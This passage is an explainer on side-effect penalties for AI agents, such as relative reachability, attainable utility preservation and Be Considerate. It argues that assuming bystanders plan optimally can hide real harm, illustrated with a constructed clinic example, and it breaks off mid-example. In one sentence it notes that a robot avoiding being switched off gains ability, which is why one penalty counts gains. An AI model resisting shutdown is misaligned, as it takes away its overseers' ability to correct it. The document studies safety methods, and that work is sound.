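# Assuming optimal planners when estimating what bystanders could still achieve

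## What do side-effect penalties assume about other people?

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that a system makes to its surroundings and that its task did not call for. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, because nobody told it that vases matter. A designer can add a rule about vases and another about rugs, but cannot list everything that matters. Since about 2018, several research groups have therefore looked for a general term in the robot's objective that would discourage needless damage without a list of things to spare. Most of their proposals assume that damage matters because it takes away something that somebody could otherwise have done later. They add a side-effect penalty, which lowers the AI's score when its actions reduce what somebody can still achieve.

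That definition doesn't specify who the "somebody" is. In the early penalties, it was the AI itself. Later work extended the idea to bystanders, the people or other agents who share the environment but whose goals the AI wasn't asked to serve. Estimating what a bystander could still achieve requires an assumption about how she will behave. The convenient assumption is that she knows everything relevant and will find the best plan available to her.

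### States, policies and values in a shared kitchen

Researchers usually describe such settings as Markov decision processes (MDPs). For example, a household robot might share a kitchen with one flatmate. The state is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the robot and the flatmate stand, whether the fridge is open, and which cupboard holds the flour. An action is a single move, such as stepping left or closing a door, and it leads to a next state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A reward is a number for how good a state is for the task. A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation.

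Reward that comes later counts for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks it once for every step of delay. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r(s_k) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps. The optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$.

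Suppose the flatmate wants flour, getting it is worth 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The shortest route takes two steps, so her optimal value is 0.9², or 0.81. But she habitually looks first in the cupboard where the flour used to be, so she takes five steps. Her behavioural value, the value of the policy she follows, is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Her planning gap is the difference, about 0.22. The gap is never negative, because the optimal policy is at least as good as the one she follows.

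Writing $V^*$ for a person in an MDP assumes that she has complete information as well as that she plans well. A policy in an MDP takes the state as its input, and the state includes what is inside closed cupboards. A person following an optimal policy goes straight to the flour, because the model cannot represent her not knowing where it is.

### The parts of a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, took the penalty apart into pieces that a designer can choose separately. At each step the robot receives

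$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task (here it may depend on the action $a_t$ as well), $s'$ is a baseline state with which to compare the real one, $d$ measures how far the real state deviates from the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The weight is what separates damage in passing from damage that the task needs. A robot can walk round a vase at the cost of a few seconds, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable $\lambda$ the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut through the vase and stays below the large reward for the omelette.

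Other people first appear in this literature in the choice of baseline. The obvious baseline is the state in which the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he has eaten, the starting state can't be reached again, so a robot that has to keep its options intact has a reason to take the dish off the belt, and it did so with the measures of lost ability described below. Comparing with a world in which the robot had done nothing all along removes this interference, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But a robot that earns its reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put the vase back, to return the world to the baseline. The remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. With either inaction baseline, the robot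 leaves the sushi alone because the customer would have eaten it by default, and no term in the formula measures his ability to eat.

The measure of lost ability that Krakovna and colleagues proposed is relative reachability. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. The penalty averages the losses over all states in the set $S$:

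$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, a state that moves from one step away to three steps away adds 0.9 − 0.729, or 0.171, to the sum. A state that drops out of reach adds its full former reachability. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, longer routes add nothing, and only states that become unreachable count. The averaging matters because cruder measures give the same maximum penalty to any irreversible act, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. In a test where the robot had to push a box out of its way, it pushed the box to the side under relative reachability, where it could still move the box again, but jammed it into a corner under the cruder measure.

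Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced "states the robot can reach" with "objectives the robot can pursue". Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts from a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that need have nothing to do with the task. For each one the robot learns a Q-function, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally for $R_i$ from then on. The penalty compares an action with the do-nothing action $\varnothing$:

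$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The robot's total reward is then $R(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$, where the scale, usually the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, makes the penalty independent of the units of reward. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it because a robot that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

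Random objectives worked surprisingly well. The default was 30, but five were enough to keep the robot from its typical side effects in small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one in SafeLife, a game based on the Game of Life cellular automaton. In the version where new cells appear at random, the penalized agent caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty. The likely explanation is that abilities are correlated, since damage such as a wrecked room is bad for most purposes.

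Then there is the future-task reward, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It pays the robot for staying able to do a job that nobody has assigned yet:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \lambda\, D(s) \sum_{i} F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next job will be goal $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the optimal policy for goal $i$ takes from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. To avoid the sushi problem, the full version adds an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task and then sets out for the same goal. The robot gets the reward only when both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by keeping open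 an option that would have closed by itself. In a deterministic environment, this reduces to $\min(V_i^*(s), V_i^*(s'))$ for each goal, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

All three formulas use an optimal policy. Relative reachability maximizes over policies ($\max_\pi$), and the future-task reward uses the optimal policy's value, $V_i^*$. In attainable utility preservation, the optimal policy is implicit in the learning rule, which updates each Q-function towards the value of the best next action.

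### From the robot's ability to the person's

Optimal planning is a natural assumption when estimating what a robot itself could still achieve. The robot is an optimiser, and the usual learning algorithms estimate optimal values anyway. The assumption also fits the reason for the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the future-task paper that side effects matter "because we may want the agent to perform other tasks" in the same place. Turner and colleagues want designers to be able to replace a flawed objective once they notice the flaw, so the robot should not destroy what the corrected objective requires before then. If the robot turns out to plan worse than $V^*$ implies, its owners can train it further.

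Turner and colleagues deliberately leave the bystander out of their side-effect penalty. "We neither assume nor model the presence of another agent," they write in the SafeLife paper. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked Alex Turner why the penalty measures the robot's abilities instead of the person's. Filan said a broken vase is bad because he can no longer put it on his table, which sounds like a loss of his own ability, not the robot's. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason, since a designer knows the robot's possible actions but has no good way to write down a human's. He also gave a substantive reason: if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how bad things can get for them. He added that the robot's ability does not always correspond to the person's. A robot might, for example,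 be able to get through more coffee per minute.

Turner's floor assumes that a capable robot will later act on the person's behalf, so it doesn't apply to a flatmate who fetches her own flour. One can apply the formula to her directly by letting $V^*$ stand for her optimal value, given her arms, her height and her goals. The maximum then runs over every policy her body could carry out, including those that would never occur to her. Nobody will retrain her until she plans optimally, so a penalty on losses in her $V^*$ protects value she may never achieve. The formula looks the same for a robot and a person, which is probably why it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

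### Whose body is in the formula?

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, were among those who took that step. Their learning agent acts first and finishes. Other agents use the same environment afterwards, each with a fixed policy that the learner cannot influence. When the learner stops in a state $s'$, it receives on top of its own reward a bonus of

$$\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

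(leaving out the discount factor), where each $V$ is a possible value function of someone who comes later, $P(V)$ is its probability, and the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much the learner gives up for others.

They compared this with two other learners in a simulated kitchen where each action subtracts one point. One learner had no bonus, and the other had a bonus that measured its own ability to do the next cook's job. The own-ability bonus is modeled on the future-task reward but omits the reference state. Each pair below gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next agent, compared with what each would need if it started from the initial state and pursued only its own task.

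| What the bonus measures | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Acting agent's own ability | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next agent's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an agent without the bonus leaves the fridge open and the remaining food spoils. Closing the door takes one extra step. Both cooks have the same abilities, so it makes no difference whose ability the bonus measures. In Cookies, the learner helps the next cook by taking one step to turn on an oven it does not need, which saves the next cook two steps.

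The two scoring rules give different results in Peanut and Salt. In Peanut, the learner has contaminated the kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. Cleaning takes one step and disinfecting takes two. A learner that assumes it will be the next cook has no allergy, so it only cleans, and the allergic cook cannot work at all. In Salt, the learner has to put the shaker back on the shelves. The learner is tall, and if it expects to be the next cook, it may choose the top shelf, which adds a step for the shorter person.

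These errors concern people's physical limits. Even with perfect planning, the short cook loses a step and the allergic cook has no dinner. Nobody in the four scenarios overlooks the salt or keeps looking for it in its old place. The experiment makes a good case for scoring a bystander by her own abilities, but it doesn't show whether a designer should assume she uses them optimally.

### Who has to be an optimal planner?

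The strictest form of the optimal assumption comes from symbolic planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of discrete actions that leads from a start to a goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to the agency of other agents in the same environment. One of their classes, the goal side effect, is a goal that another agent could reach before the AI acted and can reach by no plan afterwards. Any plan will do. In a world without chance this is optimal value with the discounting switched off, and a plan of four hundred steps counts for exactly as much as a plan of four. (They also define policy side effects, which concern goals that an agent's existing policy used to reach.)

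Formally, *Be Considerate* is much more permissive, because its $V$ can be any function from states to numbers. A designer can use each bystander's optimal value, $V^*$, or the value of the policy the bystander actually follows, $V^\pi$, even if that bystander always looks in the wrong cupboard first. The framework describes the others as following fixed policies, which fits $V^\pi$ at least as well as $V^*$.

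In one experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, six agents want to play with a doll. Each enters the grid at a different point and loses one point per step. The researchers gave the learner each agent's optimal value function. When the learner's bonus is based on the average across agents, it leaves the doll close to the majority. When the bonus is based on the worst-off agent, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. When only losses relative to the initial state count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would hurt agent 6. All of these results depend on the assumption that every agent walks straight to the doll.

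Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, has a workshop that agents can open only with a single shared key. The learner makes a box, and then a second agent tries to make one. As before, the second agent's policy is designed to maximise its own reward, so it makes the best use of whatever the learner leaves. With no caring coefficient, the learner keeps the key. With a small one, it returns the key before leaving and loses little reward. With a large one, it hauls so much material for the second agent that the average reward of the two falls.

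One experiment in the first preprint version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) departs from this pattern. Both agents acted in Craft-World at the same time, and the second followed a hand-written policy: fetch the key if it is there, then the hammer, then wood, and if the key is missing, wait at the lower storage spot until somebody returns it. The learner's bonus was a share of the reward the second agent actually collected under this policy, which makes it a behavioural score. A selfish learner earned −24 and left the second agent with −123. Returning the key lowered the learner's score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, so the learner began returning it once the caring coefficient passed 1/90. Above a coefficient of 1, the learner let the other agent go first, and the scores became −33 for the learner and −25 for the other agent. The hand-written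 policy is fairly sensible, though, and nobody measured how far it falls short of the best one. The experiment shows that scoring a bystander by the policy she follows takes no new mathematics, provided that policy is known. The preprint acknowledges that it does not address how to acquire a realistic distribution over value functions, and the later version warns that an inaccurate one could lead to harmful behaviour.

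A variant of the same framework describes bystanders by their "options" instead of using value functions. An option is a ready-made skill that consists of a policy, a set of states in which the skill can start and a rule for when it stops. The learner gets credit for each skill that others can still start. In the test, five agents needed a key to collect packages, and some of them could not enter every room. At a coefficient of 1, the learner dropped the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At 5 it chose a room open to four of them, and at 25 it walked to the common area. Because every option includes its own policy, the learner gets credit for preserving a routine that somebody already has, not merely a conceivable route. However, the credit depends only on whether the skill can start, not on how well it then goes.

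In Empathic Q-learning, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues discuss among earlier work, the AI estimates the reward it would get if it swapped places with the other agent. This method therefore assumes that the other agent has the AI's planning ability and preferences.

### Empowerment

A separate line of research scores people by their influence over the future, without reference to any goal. The quantity is called empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built an assistant that tries to increase it. Theirs is a method of assistance and not a side-effect penalty, but it needs the same ingredient, an estimate of what a person can still bring about. The formal definition is

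$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I\big[\vec{A}_T;\, S_T \mid s\big]$$

where $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state at the end of it, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of actions tells one about the outcome. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. If chance plays no part, it is simply the logarithm of the number of different end states that some sequence of $T$ actions can produce, so eight possible outcomes make three bits.

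This formula assumes a person with no goal, yet it counts every end state she could reach in full, however obscure the sequence of actions that leads there, just as it would for an optimal planner. But she has to fix her whole sequence in advance, because the definition gives her no feedback along the way. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, but in a noisy one it makes her less capable than a real person, who can see the results of her actions and adjust.

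Du and colleagues do not assume that the human plans optimally. They say that the human may not act rationally, and their assistant does not know the human's policy or goal. Because channel capacity is too slow to compute while a person plays, they replaced it with a proxy that simulates random action sequences from the current state and measures how widely the end points scatter. Their user study ran ten simulations per state.

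Using ten random walks as a proxy for channel capacity replaces a very capable human with one who acts at random. If a cupboard has a three-digit lock, channel capacity over a long enough horizon counts everything inside as available, because one of the thousand combinations opens it. Ten random attempts miss the right combination about 99% of the time, so the proxy usually treats the contents as unavailable. This is closer to the truth for someone who does not know the code. But ten random walks will also fail to find the front door of most flats, so the proxy leaves out things people do every day.

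The crude model still worked fairly well. In a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated human on all four sides, the assistant with the random proxy freed the human to reach its goal in all of 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from a long list of candidates succeeded in half. The human was slower with the proxy, needing 6.7 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when the assistant used a better estimate of empowerment. Twenty volunteers then played Lunar Lander, a difficult landing game, with an AI copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot had the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. These experiments did not measure harm to bystanders, but they suggest that an AI can act usefully even when its model of a person is badly wrong about planning, at least where the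 main task is to keep the craft stable.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the policy a person actually follows, an assumption between ideal and random planning. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the person's current action and later states under that policy. The paper contrasts this with earlier work, including *AvE*, on the highest empowerment achievable under any policy. That description fits the definition in *AvE* but hardly fits the ten random simulations used to steer the lander. The choice of policy is partly practical, since samples of what people do are easier to get than samples of what better versions of them would do.

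Set side by side, the methods look like this:

| Method | Whose ability it scores | How that agent behaves in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | the AI's | best policy for reaching each state |
| Attainable utility preservation | the AI's | best policy for each auxiliary objective |
| Future-task reward | the AI's | best policy for each possible goal |
| Goal side effects | other agents' | any plan that works |
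| *Be Considerate*, formula | other agents' | whatever the designer supplies |
| *Be Considerate*, doll and sequential Craft-World | other agents' | optimally for its own reward |
| *Be Considerate*, simultaneous Craft-World | the second agent's | by a hand-written rule |
| Empowerment, definition | the human's | best spread of action sequences, without feedback |
| Empowerment, random proxy | the human's | at random |
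| Effective empowerment | the human's | as it currently does |

Side-effect penalties that score other people usually assume they plan optimally, though there are only a few such methods. Counting every published formula that contains $V^*$ would overstate how common the assumption is, because the three best-known ones include only the AI. The assumption is built into the goal side effect and, with the reservation about feedback, into the definition of empowerment. *Be Considerate* uses it in its main demonstrations, although its formula doesn't require it. Two of the exceptions, the random proxy and effective empowerment, exist partly because optimal behaviour is harder to compute or sample. The assumption is therefore a common habit rather than a mathematical requirement. None of these experiments holds a person's body and goal fixed while varying only how well she plans, so they don't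 show how much the assumption harms her.

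## How can an optimal-planner estimate miss real harm?

Even without such an experiment, simple algebra shows when the assumption gives the wrong answer. Take one person with one goal. Let $s$ be the state that would have come about if the AI had done nothing, and $s'$ the state after it acted. Write $G(s)$ for her planning gap, $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$. What she loses in practice is the fall in her behavioural value from $s$ to $s'$. Substituting $V^* - G$ for $V^{\pi}$ in both states and regrouping the terms gives

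$$\underbrace{V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s')}_{\text{behavioural loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{V^*(s) - V^*(s')}_{\text{optimal loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{G(s') - G(s)}_{\text{growth of the gap}}$$

This identity follows from the definition of the gap, so it holds for any person and any action, but it is no evidence about how large real gaps are. Poor planning alone doesn't make the optimal-planner estimate wrong, because the estimate is exact if and only if the AI's action leaves the gap unchanged. For example, the flatmate in the kitchen has a planning gap of 0.22. If her gap is still 0.22 after the robot has acted, she has lost exactly what an ideal planner would have lost.

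If the gap between what an optimal planner could achieve and what the bystander would actually achieve grows, she loses more than the estimate implies. This missed harm typically happens when the AI removes the route she would have taken and leaves one she wouldn't find. If the gap shrinks, the estimate overstates her loss, and the penalty protects options that nobody uses.

Because the gap is never negative, the optimal estimate can overstate her loss by at most the gap before the action, $G(s)$, and understate it by at most the gap afterwards, $G(s')$. Researchers can estimate $G(s)$ by watching people in the world as it is, but to estimate $G(s')$ they have to predict how people will cope with a change the AI hasn't made yet. Missed harm is therefore harder to bound in advance than overprotection.

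### The clinic and the archive

This constructed example uses numbers that make both errors large. An AI that manages a building has to close one of two passages for a repair. Action A blocks the main door of a clinic. Action B locks the only route to an archive.

The clinic closes without notice on 5% of days, so visitors who use the main door get in with probability 0.95. A back entrance works equally well, but it needs a keypad code that only 10% of visitors would find. The route to the archive appears on no map or sign, so people who want the archive find it only 1% of the time, while an ideal planner always does.

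| Goal and situation | Optimal value | Behavioural value | Planning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, main door open | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Clinic, after action A | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| Archive, route open | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Archive, after action B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action A has an optimal loss of 0 because anyone who knows the code can use the back entrance just as well as the front. Its behavioural loss is 0.95 − 0.095 = 0.855. Action B has an optimal loss of 1 and a behavioural loss of 0.01. An AI that must choose between them picks A under the optimal penalty. If a thousand people want to visit each place, A keeps 855 out of the clinic, while B would have kept 10 out of the archive.

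A designer can't correct this by increasing the penalty's weight $\lambda$, because that multiplies both losses by the same number and A's loss is still zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still defines attainable utility preservation by optimal Q-values, lists the lack of a principled way to choose $\lambda$ among the method's limitations, but no choice of $\lambda$ would help here. Weighting each goal by the number of people who pursue it doesn't help either, since B's loss stays above zero as long as anybody might want the archive. Under the behavioural penalty, the archive would have to matter 85.5 times as much as the clinic for A's penalty to be no larger than B's.

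Adding up losses over many goals can hide the problem. An AI that took both actions would have a total optimal loss of 1 and a total behavioural loss of 0.865. These totals are fairly close only because two large errors with opposite signs partly cancel. A designer who checked the optimal penalty against people's total losses might conclude that the penalty works, even though the AI would still choose the wrong door.

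The optimal penalty also gives the AI no reason to take easy precautions. Suppose it could post the code beside the blocked door, so that 90% of visitors could use the back entrance. The behavioural loss would fall from 0.855 to 0.095. The optimal loss would stay at 0 because the ideal planner already knew the code, so the AI would have no incentive to spend even a little effort posting it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead makes its measure of human power depend on a model of how people decide, so that an AI has incentives to share information, reduce uncertainty and improve people's ability to think and cooperate.

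### Why a broken vase doesn't reveal the error

The assumption is nearly harmless in the usual vase example. Before the robot breaks the vase, anyone who wants to put flowers in it can easily do so, so her gap is close to zero. Afterwards nobody can, so the gap is exactly zero. The optimal and behavioural losses are therefore almost the same, as they are whenever an action completely removes an option that was easy to use.

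An optimal-planner estimate misses real harm only when there is a substitute, another way to the goal that an ideal planner would use and the person would not. Klassen and colleagues define classes of side effect that show this in a world without chance, where a person's value is 1 if she reaches her goal and 0 if she doesn't. They observe that an action that makes a goal unreachable also causes every policy that used to reach it to fail, but that an action can make a policy fail while the goal stays reachable. If that policy is the one she follows, the optimal loss is 0 and the behavioural loss is 1. They suggest that avoiding such interference could save other agents "the effort of replanning", but the clinic visitors who never find the code also fail to reach their goal.

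Their observation doesn't cover the archive, because it concerns only policies that reached the goal beforehand. If a person's policy never reached the archive, locking the route is a goal side effect that does her no harm in practice. Keeping the route open may still be worthwhile, for example because somebody might put up a sign one day, but an optimal loss of 1 doesn't measure how likely that is.

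An optimal-planner estimate probably misses harm more often as the AI's model of the world becomes more detailed. In a small grid, the robot may block the only path to a goal, but in a realistic model of a town, an ideal planner can nearly always find another way, such as borrowing a key, climbing through a window or persuading a caretaker. Each extra option can raise the optimal value that remains after the AI acts, but it doesn't help a person who wouldn't think of it. If her optimal value was already close to its maximum before the AI acted, the measured loss shrinks towards zero for almost any action short of destroying the goal itself. Improving the model of the town can therefore make the harm estimate worse, unless the model of the people in it improves too.

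### Better for an ideal planner, worse for her

An action can even raise a person's optimal value while making her worse off. Suppose the robot moves the flour to a cupboard one step from where the flatmate usually stands. Her optimal value rises from 0.81 to 0.9. But she now searches two wrong cupboards before finding it and takes seven steps instead of five, so her behavioural value falls from 0.59 to 0.48. The optimal loss is −0.09, but she has lost about 0.11 because the gap between the two values has grown by about 0.20.

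How a penalty treats this case depends on whether it counts gains. The loss-only bonus of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gives the robot credit for $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state. Moving the flour leaves that credit unchanged under optimal values. Their basic bonus has no cap, so with optimal values it would reward the robot for moving the flour.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives a mild example of missed harm in a simulated kitchen. A robot had to cook with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and could leave them in either cupboard afterwards. When it assumed that the human could see inside closed cupboards, it put everything in the cupboard she could reach in fewer steps. In the run where she wanted the utensils, she looked in their old place first and lost a step. The researchers wrote her policy by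 hand, so the result shows that this can happen in a simulation, but not how often people would behave this way.

### When the error is small

Many designers only need the penalty to rank the AI's possible actions correctly. This is easier than getting each loss right. When two actions start from the same situation, the gap before the action is the same for both and cancels out. The difference between their behavioural losses is

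$$L^{\pi}_A - L^{\pi}_B = \big(L^*_A - L^*_B\big) + \big(G(s'_A) - G(s'_B)\big)$$

where $L$ stands for a loss and $s'_A$ and $s'_B$ are the states that the two actions lead to. The ranking depends only on the gaps that remain afterwards. If they are equal, the optimal penalty ranks the actions correctly, however large the gaps are. If every gap is smaller than some number $\varepsilon$, the ranking can be wrong only when the optimal losses differ by less than $\varepsilon$. In the constructed example, A leaves a total gap of 1.845 over the two goals and B leaves none, so the ranking reverses although the optimal losses differ by 1.

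A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct decision about whether to act at all. Suppose each of three actions would increase the gap by 0.3, compared with doing nothing. The optimal penalty ranks the three correctly but makes each look 0.3 less harmful than it is. An AI that weighs the penalty against the reward for its task will act in some cases where it should have done nothing.

The assumption is also harmless if people achieve the same fraction of the optimal value everywhere. If that fraction is $c$, the behavioural loss is $c$ times the optimal loss for every action, and the designer can adjust $\lambda$ to compensate. This is true of somebody who fails one time in ten at whatever she attempts. It isn't true of the clinic's visitors, because they achieve all of the optimal value through the main door and a tenth of it through the back entrance.

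Learning reduces missed harm over time. Suppose the same people come to the clinic once a week for ten weeks, and 10% of them know the code in the first week and 90% from the second week on. The average behavioural loss over the ten weeks is then 0.171, instead of the 0.855 it would be if the share stayed at 10%. Learning doesn't reduce the loss this way at a clinic whose visitors mostly come once.

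#### What discounting can and cannot register

Discounting, as in the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, lowers the value of a longer route by an amount that depends on $\gamma$. If the robot blocks the flatmate's shortest path to the flour, and the best remaining path takes six steps instead of two, her optimal value at a $\gamma$ of 0.9 falls from 0.81 to 0.53. At a $\gamma$ of 0.996, it falls only from 0.992 to 0.976, so the detour barely changes the estimate.

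A designer might therefore choose a lower $\gamma$ to make detours count for more. But Turner and colleagues found that in attainable utility preservation, low values of $\gamma$ substantially penalized the robot for merely moving, since its estimates of its own abilities then depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. A $\gamma$ of about 0.996 worked best in their box-pushing test. The penalty for moving might be smaller if it were based on effects on other people's abilities, because the robot's position would then matter only if it got in somebody's way.

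No value of $\gamma$ accounts for the effort of finding the detour, because discounting counts only the steps along the optimal route. It leaves out wrong turnings, phone calls and time spent looking for somebody to ask. In the clinic example, the back entrance is as close as the main door, so discounting doesn't change the optimal loss of A. At a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the back entrance would have to be about 22 steps farther away for the optimal value to fall by the same 90% as the behavioural value, so discounting would match the effect of the hidden code only by coincidence.

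### Three reasons people fall short

People miss the best plan for different reasons, which a better model of them has to distinguish. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person cannot reach her goals with the maximum probability because of exploration, imperfect implementation of actions, limited information, other people's behaviour, and cognitive limits that may depend on the situation. For one person in a fixed environment, most of the shortfall comes from missing information, limited computation and imperfect execution.

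The planning gap splits along these lines. Let $V^I$ be the value of the best policy that uses only what she can observe. Let $V^P$ be the value of the plan she settles on, if she carries it out without a slip. Then

$$G = \underbrace{(V^* - V^I)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(V^I - V^P)}_{\text{limited computation}} + \underbrace{(V^P - V^{\pi})}_{\text{imperfect execution}}$$

The information and computation terms can't be negative. The execution term usually isn't negative either, though a person may occasionally get a better result by mistake than from the action they intended.

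A few added details in the constructed clinic illustrate the difference. Of every 100 visitors, 40 have received the code by email, and the other 60 have no way to get it. Of the 40 with the code, 15 work out that it is for the back entrance, and 10 of those type it correctly before the keypad locks. The gap of 0.855 consists of 0.57 for missing information, 0.2375 for limited computation and 0.0475 for imperfect execution.

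More thought would not help the 60 visitors who lack the code. Klassen and colleagues give a similar example in *Epistemic Side Effects*, in which one person changes another's password. An optimal policy in an MDP would type the new password, just as it goes straight to the flour. Representing the owner's ignorance requires a partially observable model, in which an agent receives observations instead of the full state. Klassen and colleagues explain that a state alone then no longer has a well-defined value. Two visitors can stand at the same locked door, and the one who has read the email is more likely to get in. The value must therefore depend on the history of observations $h$ as well as the state, and *Epistemic Side Effects* writes it as $V^{\pi}(h, s)$.

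A designer could still assume perfect planning but no longer assume complete knowledge. In the example, this would raise the estimated loss from blocking the main door from 0 to 0.57, two thirds of the real loss. If the clinic had emailed the code to everyone and visitors still failed to connect it with the back entrance, this change would leave the estimate at 0.

Limited computation stops the 25 visitors who have the email but don't make the connection. They would do better with more time, a simpler building or fewer messages to read. Imperfect execution stops the 5 who mistype the code. If visitors slipped equally often at every door, the error would be a constant fraction of the optimal value, which a designer could absorb into $\lambda$. But visitors are more likely to slip at a keypad than at an open door, so replacing an open door with a keypad increases the error.

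It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone which source is responsible for the planning gap. A visitor who looks at the keypad and walks away may not have the code, or may have it in her inbox without realising what it is for. Records of who gets in can therefore show how large the gap is, but not whether a notice, a simpler layout or a keypad that allows for mistakes would close it.

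## What is lost when goals stay reachable but familiar plans fail?

An AI can leave all of people's goals reachable and still break the plans they use to reach them. Klassen and colleagues defined separate scores for lost goals and broken plans, and computed both in a set of small planning problems. In seven of the ten main problems, a plan that disregarded other agents made none of their goals unreachable, but together those seven plans broke 26 of the 34 plans the other agents might have followed.

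### Two phases and two scores

In the model, several agents share an environment, and each has its own set of actions. The acting agent goes first and carries out a plan for its own goal. Then one agent, possibly the same one, carries out a plan of its own. Roommates who share a kitchen and cook one at a time are an example. The acting agent has only a list of goals or plans that the others might pursue next. It doesn't negotiate with them or assume that they will cooperate.

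Let $s'$ be the state after the acting agent's plan. The scores add up the goal side effects and policy side effects of that plan, counting only goals that were reachable and policies that worked beforehand:

$$\text{goal score} = \sum_{(g,i)} w(g,i)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } g \text{ from } s'\,\big]$$

$$\text{policy score} = \sum_{(g,\pi)} w(g,\pi)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,\pi \text{ does not reach } g \text{ from } s'\,\big]$$

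The first sum runs over a list of goal-agent pairs, and the second over a list of goal-policy pairs. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight. If each weight is the probability that an agent will pursue that goal next, the goal score is the probability that the next agent's goal is out of reach. The weights can also stand for importance. Klassen and colleagues point out in their slides that it may be worth preserving other agents' freedom to choose a goal even if nobody expects them to choose it.

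When a goal becomes unreachable, every policy that used to reach it fails, because any policy that still worked would make the goal reachable. But a policy can also fail while the goal stays reachable through another policy. Klassen and colleagues call this Observation 1.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

The main example is a grid in which a robot truck drives to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three goals. With every weight set to 1, both scores are 3.

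The truck can clean up to three cells on the way, but it would have to clean four to save all three goals. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, compared different choices of cells:

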